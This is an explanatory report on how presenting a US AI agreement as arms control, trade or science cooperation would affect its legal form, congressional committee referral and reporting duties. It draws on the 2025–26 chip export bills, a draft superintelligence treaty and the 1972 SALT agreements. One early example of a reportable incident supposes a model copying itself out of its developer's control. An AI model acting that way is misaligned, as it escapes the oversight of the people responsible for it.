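# Framing an AI agreement as arms control, trade or technology cooperation

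## How the United States makes international commitments, and what a label can change

An international commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments about how they will build, restrain or share information on AI systems. The United States can make such a promise in several legal forms, from a treaty that needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to a joint statement that needs no vote. Officials also have some freedom in how they frame a commitment, meaning which policy field they present it as belonging to. They can present it as a security agreement in the tradition of arms control, as a trade agreement, or as scientific cooperation.

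The United States and another government might each promise to tell the other quickly when an AI system on their territory causes grave harm or comes close to it, for example when a model copies itself out of its developer's control or an automated attack takes down part of a power grid. Security officials would call the promise a confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. A government that knows the cause of a blackout is less likely to treat it as an attack. Trade officials could describe the same promise as product safety, with regulators exchanging notices of defects so that firms can sell AI services across the border with fewer separate checks. A science agency would call it data-sharing, a way for researchers on both sides to pool reports of failures and learn why they happen. The operative sentence, that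 each party shall notify the other, need not change under any of these labels.

That choice of description could affect the commitment's fate in Washington in four ways, any of which could hold without the others. First, it could affect which congressional committees handle the commitment, since both chambers divide their work by subject. Second, it could affect the legal vehicle, meaning the form in which the United States makes the commitment, because officials look to precedent and each field has its own. Third, it could change which statutes apply. One law restricts how the president may commit the country to limit its arms, and another, trade promotion authority, guarantees qualifying trade agreements a vote without amendments while it is in force. Fourth, Republicans and Democrats may respond differently to a deal about preventing war than to one about commerce or research.

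With all four, it is easy to confuse relabelling a text with changing its content. Relabelling changes the title, the preamble and the speeches around the text, but only a change of content alters what a government must do. Someone who proposes a "trade version" of incident notice often wants to add a tariff concession or access to a market, and someone who proposes a "security version" may want to add limits on military systems. If trade law then applies to the first and arms control law to the second, that is because of the added obligations, not the label. The choice of which department signs, and under what legal authority, is not clearly a change of either kind, since the Pentagon and the Commerce Department could sign identical notice clauses. Framing influences that choice without settling it, and the outcome under at least one statute depends entirely on it.

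### The four legal vehicles

| Legal vehicle | Who must approve it | Binding in international law? | How it takes effect at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | Some provisions operate directly as law, others need an act of Congress |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, before or after signature | Yes | Through the statute that authorises or approves it |
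| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Within the president's own powers, and subject to existing statutes |
| Non-binding instrument | Nobody outside the executive branch | No | It has no legal force; agencies act on powers they already hold |

In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states, but American usage is narrower. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), its manual's chapter on making agreements, reserves the word for agreements that enter into force only after the Senate consents, "regardless of their title, designation, or form". The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, including reservations and statements of how it understands the text.

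Congress can authorize a congressional-executive agreement in advance, approve the signed text afterwards, or require both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Advance permission varies widely in scope. The Foreign Assistance Act lets the president provide military assistance on whatever terms he decides will strengthen American security, while the CLOUD Act permits data-sharing agreements only with countries that meet a detailed set of privacy conditions. Some laws instead require the executive branch to submit a proposed text and wait, and under some of these the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. Congress uses this arrangement most often for trade.

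A sole executive agreement rests on the president's constitutional powers, such as those of commander-in-chief or of representing the nation abroad, and may not contradict a statute. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements when they settled claims against foreign governments, but the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) finds little other judicial detail on how far those powers reach. In practice, the executive branch has used these agreements for more than settling claims. Since late 2023 the State Department has cited the president's constitutional authority alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay. It has cited the same authority even for multilateral economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries, without seeking approval from Congress.

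The line between this form and the congressional-executive agreement is also less clean than the table suggests. Statutes are the authority the department cites most often for its executive agreements, yet some of the statutes it cites contain no express permission to make an agreement at all. (The president can also conclude an agreement under a treaty that the Senate has already approved, though the department seldom relies on a treaty alone.)

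Non-binding instruments carry political weight but no legal obligation. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, points out that governments can conclude them faster than binding agreements and can usually end them at once, and that a breach triggers no legal sanction. They are common, making up 88 of the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025.

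For a commitment to report AI incidents, the legal effect at home may matter more than the effect abroad, because the government would have to get much of the information from private AI companies. If existing law does not require those companies to disclose incidents, a joint statement cannot require it either, and a sole executive agreement probably could not. In that case, the United States would be promising to share only what it happened to learn. Requiring companies to disclose incidents would almost certainly take an act of Congress, however the agreement was labeled.

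### How the State Department chooses

Officials first have to decide whether a text is binding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) makes the parties' intention the key factor and provides that "the title of the agreement will not be determinative". An agreement is more likely to be binding if its undertakings are precise and there is an objective way to tell whether a party has performed them. A promise to "share information on AI risks as appropriate" would probably be too vague to bind. A duty to notify a named office within 24 hours of any incident above a stated threshold would be much more likely to be binding, even under the heading "joint statement".

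The title is still evidence of whether the negotiators meant to be bound. If they avoid the usual form of an international agreement, with its final clauses and date of entry into force, lawyers may infer that they did not. But labeling a document scientific does not by itself keep it from being an international agreement. The regulation lists substantial scientific or technical cooperation, including exchanging information and pooling data, as an example of what may be one.

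If the text is binding, the department follows an internal procedure named Circular 175, after a circular of 1955, to authorise it and choose its form. The manual lists eight factors:

- how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
- whether the parties intend it to affect state laws;
- whether it can take effect without new legislation;
- past American practice with similar agreements;
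- the preference of Congress;
- the degree of formality the parties want;
- how long the agreement will last, and how urgent it is;
- general international practice with similar agreements.

Each request must include a memorandum of law that discusses the authority for the form officials recommend. When the form is seriously in doubt, the department's lawyers consult its legislative affairs bureau and can refer the question to the Secretary of State. In such cases, the department also consults congressional leaders and committees as it sees fit.

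The agreement's title is not on the list. The first three factors concern what the agreement does, so renaming it doesn't change them. Framing can matter where the list refers to "similar" agreements, because it affects which precedents lawyers look up. Lawyers who think of incident notice as a confidence-building measure will look up hotlines and military notification agreements, while lawyers who think of it as research cooperation will look up agreements on sharing data. They may find different past practices. Framing can also affect the preference of Congress, because members on different committees may want different things. A label can therefore influence the choice of vehicle when the content leaves that choice open, as it may well do for a short promise to exchange information. It has far less influence when the agreement binds companies, costs money or limits weapons.

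The subject of an agreement also affects how much authority Congress can claim over it. Congress has broad authority over trade agreements because it has the power to regulate foreign commerce, but it has little over the recognition of foreign governments, which is the president's power. Mentioning markets in an agreement's preamble, however, does not turn a duty to report AI incidents into a regulation of commerce.

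Past reports show that the legal authority cited for an agreement tends to follow its subject matter. For an agreement with Saudi Arabia on motor vehicle safety standards, the State Department relied on the US Trade Representative's general power to conclude agreements. For an agreement with Cameroon on sharing specimens, the department cited the statute on science and technology in foreign policy, along with foreign assistance law, in its February 2026 report to Congress. But these agreements really were about car standards and specimens, so they are not evidence that a new title would have changed the authority cited.

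### What Congress gets to see

The Case-Zablocki Act, which governs what the executive branch must report to Congress, is a clearer test of whether framing can change which law applies. Congress passed it in 1972, after a subcommittee discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive branch had concluded without its knowledge. The original Act covered only binding agreements, and presidents increasingly used non-binding ones, of which the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was probably the most prominent. In December 2022, Congress amended the Act to cover some non-binding instruments, starting in September 2023.

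The amended U.S. Code section *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* requires the Secretary of State to report every month on the international agreements and "qualifying" non-binding instruments concluded the previous month. The Secretary must send the texts, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each, to the party leaders in the Senate, the Speaker and the minority leader of the House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The recipients are the same whether the subject is arms, trade or technology. The State Department must also publish most of the texts, generally within 120 days of their taking effect.

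A non-binding instrument with a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. Officials judge this on the whole context, including the instrument's importance to relations with the other country, its cost, any new risk to the nation, and interest from Congress or the public. Even a technical instrument can meet this test if it matters enough to a bilateral relationship, so an incident-notice memorandum with China would be hard to exclude by calling it technical. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to seek the text of the administration's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining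 people removed from the United States, and the department included the text in its report the following month.

Neither route covers an instrument that officials sign or carry out under the authorities relied upon by the Department of Defense, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The Act excludes these instruments from the definition, so a committee chair's letter does not bring them in. Congress first passed the law because of hidden defence agreements, but when it extended the law to non-binding instruments, it left the defence ones out. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) describes nearly two years of negotiation with the executive branch, after which the White House, the State Department and the Department of Defense directly approved the text.

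A security framing could reduce what Congress sees. If officials present incident notice as a way to avoid military misunderstanding, the Pentagon becomes a natural negotiator. Its officials could sign a non-binding memorandum with a foreign defence ministry under the department's own authorities. The Act would then require no publication and no report to the foreign affairs committees. The armed services committees might learn of the memorandum through their own oversight, but the Act would not guarantee this. If the Commerce Department signed the same clause, the ordinary "significant impact" test would apply.

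Agencies face few checks when they conclude non-binding instruments. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, found that they need no specific authorisation from the State Department beforehand. Each month the department asks agencies for qualifying instruments and tells them to reply only if they have one. An agency that wrongly considered its memorandum exempt could therefore stay silent, and the auditors concluded that the department cannot be reasonably sure it identifies everything it must report.

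The label alone, however, does not trigger the exemption, which depends on whose authority the signatories rely on. The State Department has reported a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as a qualifying instrument, despite its military title. The department cited the president's constitutional power to represent the nation in foreign affairs as the authority for it, as it did for every non-binding instrument in its published reports through July 2026, including the June 2026 memorandum of understanding with Iran. A security measure signed by diplomats is reportable if it is significant enough, while an exchange of incident data signed by an intelligence agency on its own authority would be exempt even if it were labeled "scientific".

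Nobody outside the government knows how many instruments are exempt this way, though some legal scholars suspect from empirical research that the number is considerable. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 303 arrangements with foreign partners related to buying and developing equipment between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, worth $64 billion. Those 303 include both binding agreements and non-binding instruments, and they leave out other kinds of defence cooperation, so they don't show how many texts are exempt.

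Binding agreements get no such exemption. To make a duty of notice legally binding, the Pentagon would need the State Department's authorisation under Circular 175, and the Secretary of State would have to report the text to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary. The public might still not see it, since the Act excuses the department from publishing agreements that contain classified information or address military operations and exercises. A security framing can therefore keep a binding text from the public, although the law still requires the department to report it to Congress.

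Another gap, unrelated to defence, covers meetings between senior officials and their foreign counterparts. If the officials publish a general account of the outcome within 30 days, the department usually need not submit that account to Congress. A promise in a summit communiqué to give notice of incidents could fall under this rule however it is framed, though members of Congress could still read the published text.

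The Act requires the instruments it covers to be reported to Congress only once officials have signed or otherwise finalised them. Nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments in the audit reached Congress late. One agreement concluded in early November 2024 did not arrive until the end of March 2025. Even a timely report does not give members a vote, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes that "transparency is not the same as consent". The foreign affairs committees can use a text to hold hearings, press for a change in policy or seek limits on funding, but they may not know when the Pentagon has signed an exempt memorandum.

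## Which committees in Congress would receive an AI agreement

Committees have much more power over an agreement when the executive branch needs something from Congress, such as the Senate's consent to a treaty or a law that makes companies comply, than when it only has to report what officials have signed. The committee that receives the measure can hold hearings, rewrite it, send it to the full chamber or never take it up. Each chamber assigns measures to committees under rules it wrote without AI in mind.

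### How the two chambers refer a bill

Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* gives each standing committee a list of subjects in short, broad terms, such as "Export controls" or "Common defense". Many bills touch several lists, so Rule XVII sends a bill to the committee whose subject predominates in it. This is generally the subject that takes up the most text, as Oleszek explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (2021). The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes most of these decisions without floor discussion.

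The distinctions between committees' jurisdictions can be narrow. Agriculture has jurisdiction over forests on state, tribal and private land, while Energy and Natural Resources has jurisdiction over forests on federal land. A forest management bill goes to one or the other depending on which kind of land most of its text covers, even if some provisions apply to both. An AI bill would be referred in the same way. Changing its title should not change its predominant subject, but a drafter who spends forty pages on export licences and five on research grants has probably sent the bill to the committee that handles export licences.

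A bill that contains a revenue provision goes to the Finance Committee, even if that provision is only a small part of the text.

Senate bills rarely go to more than one committee. Sharing a bill ordinarily takes unanimous consent, on terms the committees have negotiated. Since 1977 the majority and minority leaders have also been able to jointly propose a shared referral, but Oleszek found no case where they had. Unusually, if another committee reports a bill that covers intelligence matters, the Intelligence Committee can ask to consider it before the Senate acts.

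The House shares bills among committees far more freely. Its rules direct the Speaker to let every committee with jurisdiction over a provision consider that provision, as far as feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. The Speaker (in practice, the House parliamentarian) names the committee with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject as primary. The other committees also receive the whole bill, but the House expects them to act only on their own parts. Once the primary committee has reported, the Speaker usually gives the others a deadline, after which the bill leaves them automatically. The primary committee rarely faces a deadline, so it is best placed to stall a bill.

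House referrals also set precedents. If the House sends a bill to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the mistake, that committee gains jurisdiction over later bills of the same type. When a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to that law belong to the committee where the bill originated. The first AI agreement that requires legislation could therefore determine which committees receive later ones, which gives committees a reason to fight over it even if they have little interest in its content.

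Congress has settled some committee referrals in advance. As of 2020, the House rulebook contained 35 sets of expedited procedures written into statutes, and some of them name the committee that must receive a measure. Trade agreements under fast-track procedure and nuclear cooperation agreements both have such procedures. AI agreements have none, so the ordinary referral rules would apply.

### Where each framing leads

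The most important entry in Rule XXV for an agreement itself gives the Foreign Relations Committee jurisdiction over "Treaties and executive agreements, except reciprocal trade agreements". The Finance Committee has jurisdiction over reciprocal trade agreements, a term that dates from the 1930s, when Congress began letting presidents exchange tariff cuts with other countries.

A security framing and a science framing would therefore both send the agreement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. That committee would have a claim to a scientific agreement even without this entry, because its list also includes international scientific affairs that relate to foreign policy. Only a trade framing could send the agreement to Finance instead, and only if the two sides exchanged trade concessions. Finance would have a weak claim to an agreement in which two governments promised to notify each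 other of AI incidents but lowered no trade barriers, even if the title included the word "trade".

The Armed Services Committee's list of subjects in Rule XXV covers the common defence, the Pentagon, and military research and development, but does not mention international agreements or arms control. The committee would have a good claim to a bill that gave the Pentagon new duties, but a much weaker claim to a diplomatic agreement, even if the preamble repeatedly mentioned war.

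Framing could have more influence on which committee receives the bill that implements an agreement. The Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. The Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee covers interstate commerce, science and technology policy, standards and measurement, and the regulation of consumer products. An AI bill could plausibly fall under any of these subjects.

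| Framing | Senate committee for the agreement itself | Senate committee for a bill carrying it out | Likely House committees for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Foreign Relations | Armed Services if the Pentagon's duties predominate; Banking if export controls do | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Trade | Finance if the parties exchange trade concessions; otherwise Foreign Relations | Finance if it has a tariff or other revenue provision; Banking if export controls predominate; Commerce if product rules do | Ways and Means for tariffs; Foreign Affairs for export controls; Energy and Commerce for product rules |
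| Science | Foreign Relations | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce |

A bill on chip exports would go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House but to the Banking Committee in the Senate, because the two chambers assign export controls differently. The House could also refer a single bill to several of the committees in the table, while the Senate would almost certainly send it to only one.

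### What happened to the chip bills

Bills to restrict exports of advanced AI chips partly test this map. They would be domestic laws rather than international agreements, but they raise the same question of whether a commercial product with military uses is a matter of trade or security. The Trump administration has treated chip exports partly as a trade matter. In December 2025 it announced that it would let Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to China, and that the Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. The bills' sponsors have presented the exports as a matter of national security.

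The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Banking Committee handles export controls, but the measure was attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that the Armed Services committees write. Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that it passed the Senate but was dropped from the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

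Banking Committee measures could survive in the defence bill. The final version, which the Senate passed by 77 votes to 20 and the president signed in December 2025, included three of the committee's priorities, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). One of them was the FIGHT China Act, on foreign investment. GAIN AI was framed as a security measure and attached to a bill that Congress passes every year, but it still failed because the White House and the industry opposed it.

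The AI OVERWATCH Act came next. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, introduced it, and his committee approved it on January 21, 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. That version sorted chips into two tiers:

- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence to export them to China, Russia or another country of concern. During that time Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale, although the president could veto it.
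- For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, the department would have to refuse a licence, with no provision for a waiver. The same rule would cover any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that met the processing thresholds of the lower tier, so that companies could not design new products to fall just under the limit.

Khawam traces the notice procedure in AI OVERWATCH to the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed congressional review of major weapons sales since 1976. In the Senate, notices of arms sales go to Foreign Relations, but notices under AI OVERWATCH would go to Banking, which handles export controls. In the House, they would go to Foreign Affairs. This is fairly good evidence that a security framing does not by itself take a subject away from its usual committee. It is weaker evidence about referral, since the sponsors chose the recipients and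 the parliamentarian did not rule on that choice.

Receiving notice of a sale could give a committee more influence than the formal power to block it. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Committees have had more influence through an informal practice in which the State Department tells them about a sale in confidence before it gives formal notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally holds the sale until they resolve the objection. The practice has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration overrode such an objection and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. AI OVERWATCH would not create a similar practice for chips, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's whole approach.

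By July 2026 AI OVERWATCH was part of the Senate's defence bill for the following year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed by the senators in charge of the defence bill, that included AI OVERWATCH and two related measures. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. The Senate's version of AI OVERWATCH shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

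*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the technology industry opposed the three bills, while three conservative groups had written to House leaders asking them to keep the measures in the final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the version from Senate Armed Services.

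The last step brought the measures back to the Banking Committee, whose Republican chair, Tim Scott, first signalled support for the chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three measures to the defence package and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. The agreed version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centres outside China. AI OVERWATCH was close to becoming law, but as of early December Congress had not yet passed the defence package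 or even released its text.

The Banking Committee was also investigating how the administration enforces the existing export rules. In July its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, used a statutory power to demand information about AI chip exports to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In December the committee subpoenaed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to get him to testify in public. He agreed to appear on December 17 after some back-and-forth over when and how, according to Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026).

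GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH had much the same framing and the same vehicle, so framing can't explain why one failed and the other came so close. Their content differed, and Nvidia's position may have changed as well. At a hearing on December 3, Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was "now" saying he was for it. (Huang said he did not recall the comment in question.)

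### One agreement and three ways to draft the law

The referral rules would be harder to apply to a much more ambitious agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft of one in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. The draft has three main obligations.

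The first is a limit on training, the computing process that produces an AI model. Governments would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

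Governments would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

Finally, governments would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, developers could keep making AI more capable through better algorithms while staying under the limit on training.

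The United States would need a law to carry out these promises, since nearly all of the obligations fall on private companies and researchers. Suppose a senator introduces a plain bill with a part on each obligation and a new independent agency to enforce them. The bill would mostly regulate how companies use computers and what research they may do. The parliamentarian would probably send it to the Commerce Committee, because that committee has jurisdiction over interstate commerce and technology policy. It should still go there if the senator renamed it the AI Arms Limitation Act, the AI Trade Stability Act or the AI Research Cooperation Act and rewrote the opening findings to match.

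To move the bill to a different committee, the drafters would have to change who enforces the limits and with what tools. The table shows three versions that do this while keeping the same limits on companies' training, chips and research. The referrals are predictions, since there has been no bill of this kind to test them against.

| Version | Who enforces it | Longest part of the text | Likely Senate committee | Likely primary committee in the House |
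|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The Pentagon approves large training runs and inspects data centres | Military inspections and the protection of secrets | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Trade | The Commerce Department's export control office licenses chips, with the limits on training and research as licence conditions | Export licensing and chip tracking | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Science | The National Institute of Standards and Technology measures training runs, registers them and reviews research | Technical standards and research review | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |

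The referral of the security version is the least certain. The bill would still govern what private companies may do in their own data centres, so Commerce could argue that it regulates business, whoever carries out the inspections. The drafters could strengthen the case for Armed Services by adding extensive provisions on the Pentagon's organisation, staff and secrecy rules, but a bill with only a few such provisions might stay with Commerce.

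The trade version would go to the Senate Banking Committee, even if its supporters chose that framing in the hope of a friendly hearing from Finance, the Senate's trade committee. Finance has jurisdiction over tariffs, import quotas and reciprocal trade agreements, and a bill that works through export licences contains none of them.

The differences between the three versions matter less in the House, where committees share bills. All three regulate business, restrict research and carry out an agreement with China, so Energy and Commerce, Science, and Foreign Affairs could each expect a share of any of them. Judiciary would probably also get any provisions that made violations a crime. Redrafting would mainly change which committee was primary. In the Senate, committees without the referral would have no formal chance to consider the bill, except that Intelligence could ask for one if the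 bill covered the draft's plan to have intelligence agencies locate hidden chips.

The drafters could also write a short bill that approved the agreement and left most of the detail to regulations. The bill's predominant subject would then be the agreement itself, so it would probably go to Foreign Relations. But Congress would be giving agencies very broad power over an industry and few instructions on how to use it.

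The drafters could add a clause to each version that puts a tariff on AI chips from any country that refuses to join. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions against those countries, and the administration's chip policy already relies on a tariff. In the Senate, all three versions would then go to Finance, because a revenue provision determines where a bill is referred, whatever else it contains. In the House, Ways and Means would receive the tariff clause, and the other committees would keep their parts of the bill. The Constitution also requires revenue bills to start in the House, so the bill could no longer start in the Senate.

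The tariff changes the bill's content, since importers would owe money they did not owe before. It is also the only change in the example whose effect on Senate referral is close to certain. Drafters who wanted to keep the bill away from the Finance Committee could put the tariff in a separate bill, but then only one of the two might pass.

### Leaders who go around committees, and treaties

Party leaders can bypass committees. Under Senate Rule XIV, if a senator objects after a bill's second reading, the bill goes onto the Senate's calendar without being referred to a committee. Leaders can also attach a measure to a larger must-pass bill, as they did with the chip bills. If they can do this whenever they like, committee jurisdiction over an AI agreement might not matter.

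The chip bills suggest that committees still have considerable influence. The three measures had advanced in House Foreign Affairs, had a place in the Senate's defence bill and had the agreement of leaders in both chambers, but the leaders still needed Scott's approval. Oleszek similarly notes that a bill that skips committee under Rule XIV would probably still need the relevant committee's support to get attention on the floor. This power is informal and depends on leaders preferring not to antagonise a chair, so a determined majority leader could ignore it. It also does not always decide the outcome. By Khawam's account, pressure from the White House and Nvidia defeated GAIN AI.

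Framing does not affect the referral of treaties, so no label could send an AI treaty to a friendlier committee. The Senate refers every treaty the president submits to its Foreign Relations Committee, whether it concerns arms, trade or technology. The committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), describe it as the only committee in either chamber with responsibility for treaties, because the House has no role in approving them.

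Foreign Relations can also decline to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the treaty then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next, unless the Senate agrees to return it to the president. A bill, by contrast, dies when a Congress ends. An AI treaty submitted in late 2026 would still be pending when the Senate majority changed in January 2027, while supporters of an unfinished AI bill would have to reintroduce it.

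But the treaty objection applies only to the vote on the treaty. If an agreement like the institute's draft took the form of a treaty, the United States would still need a law to bind companies, and that law would go through both chambers under the ordinary rules. Foreign Relations would handle the treaty, but the implementing law could go to Commerce, Banking or Armed Services. The drafters' choice of enforcing agency would matter as much as before, and the Senate could consent to a treaty that Congress then failed to implement.

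No congressional committee would vote on a simple promise to give notice of AI incidents if the United States made it as a non-binding instrument or a sole executive agreement. If Congress had to pass a law making companies report incidents to the government, the bill would probably go to the Senate Commerce Committee, whether its sponsors described it as preventing war or as making products safer. The sponsors could send it to the Armed Services Committee only by giving the Pentagon the central role, and many companies might find it harder to accept a duty to report their failures to the military.

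## The 1972 nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union

At a summit in Moscow on May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and both governments presented them as arms control. This security framing was compatible with two legal forms. Nixon sent one agreement to the Senate as a treaty and asked both houses of Congress to approve the other by joint resolution, which passes like an ordinary bill.

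### Why one summit produced two vehicles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that each side would otherwise build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Each country could defend only two areas, its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines. The ABM Treaty had no end date, while the Interim Agreement was to last five years.

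This difference came from a deadlock in the negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted to discuss only missile defences, while the United States insisted on at least starting to limit offensive weapons. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the two governments broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to seek a treaty on missile defences and only a partial constraint on offensive weapons.

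The Department of State (1972) explained the split in its letter submitting the texts to Nixon. It described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time", a holding measure until negotiators could finish a fuller treaty, and recommended a joint resolution "in these circumstances".

Before the summit, staff of the State Department and the arms control agency compared two ways to seek approval in an internal draft, *Presentation of the SALT Agreements to the Congress* (Keeny, 1972). Under one, the Senate would consent to both agreements by a two-thirds vote, and the House would pass a supportive resolution with no legal effect. Under the other, which Nixon adopted, the Senate would consent to the ABM Treaty, and both houses would approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution. The staff expected that some senators might see a joint resolution as an intrusion on the Senate's treaty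 power. They answered that the Senate could still block both agreements by rejecting the treaty, because the Interim Agreement could not take effect until the ABM Treaty did.

The staff also listed past approvals for comparison, including two arms control treaties, but their only example of approval by joint resolution was the 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters. Officials who wanted an arms agreement to be something other than a treaty were evidently willing to use a precedent from another field.

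The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 on August 3, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The two opponents, James Buckley and James Allen, called the treaty immoral because of what it made the United States give up. The House passed the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement by 330 votes to 7 on August 18, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. Support was so broad that Nixon probably could have won a two-thirds vote for the Interim Agreement too, so these votes don't show whether a joint resolution would secure approval for an agreement that a third of the Senate opposed.

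### The Jackson amendment

The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States. The State Department counted about 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers built or under construction, and 1,054 American ones. The agreement also allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States up to 710, if each retired older launchers to make room. The administration argued that American bombers, overseas bases and missiles with multiple warheads made up for the gap.

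Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on the talks, disagreed. A press report in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes his view that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". His proposed amendment to the joint resolution asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

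The Foreign Relations Committee had already sent both agreements to the floor without reservations, and until then the administration had not hinted that it would accept Jackson's reasoning. Jackson also dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to end the agreement over Soviet conduct. The Senate adopted his amendment on September 14 by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

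Congress used the amendment to tell the president what it expected from the next agreement, without changing US obligations to the Soviet Union under the Interim Agreement. Jackson succeeded without a seat on the committee that had received the measure, which shows that a committee's control over a measure can end once it reaches the floor.

The Senate had changed the joint resolution, so the House had to vote again. It accepted the new text by 308 votes to 4 on September 25, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*, and the agreement took effect on October 3. Keeny's colleagues had hoped that Congress would finish by mid-August. The treaty met that schedule, but the joint resolution missed it by more than a month. In 1972, approval by a simple majority in each house took longer than approval of the treaty because both houses had to pass the same text.

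### The rule on limiting American arms

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 helps explain why Nixon went to Congress for the Interim Agreement instead of making it on his own authority. In its original form, the act provided that no action under it or any other law could oblige the United States to disarm, or to reduce or "limit the Armed Forces or armaments", unless the president used the treaty power or Congress authorised the action by "further affirmative legislation". Congress approved the Interim Agreement through legislation.

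Congress rewrote the rule in 1994. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* (2021), keeps both exceptions but applies only to obligations that would reduce or limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The 1961 text, read literally, would have required approval for a promise to scrap a single obsolete gun. The new wording exempts trivial limits, but the section doesn't define "militarily significant".

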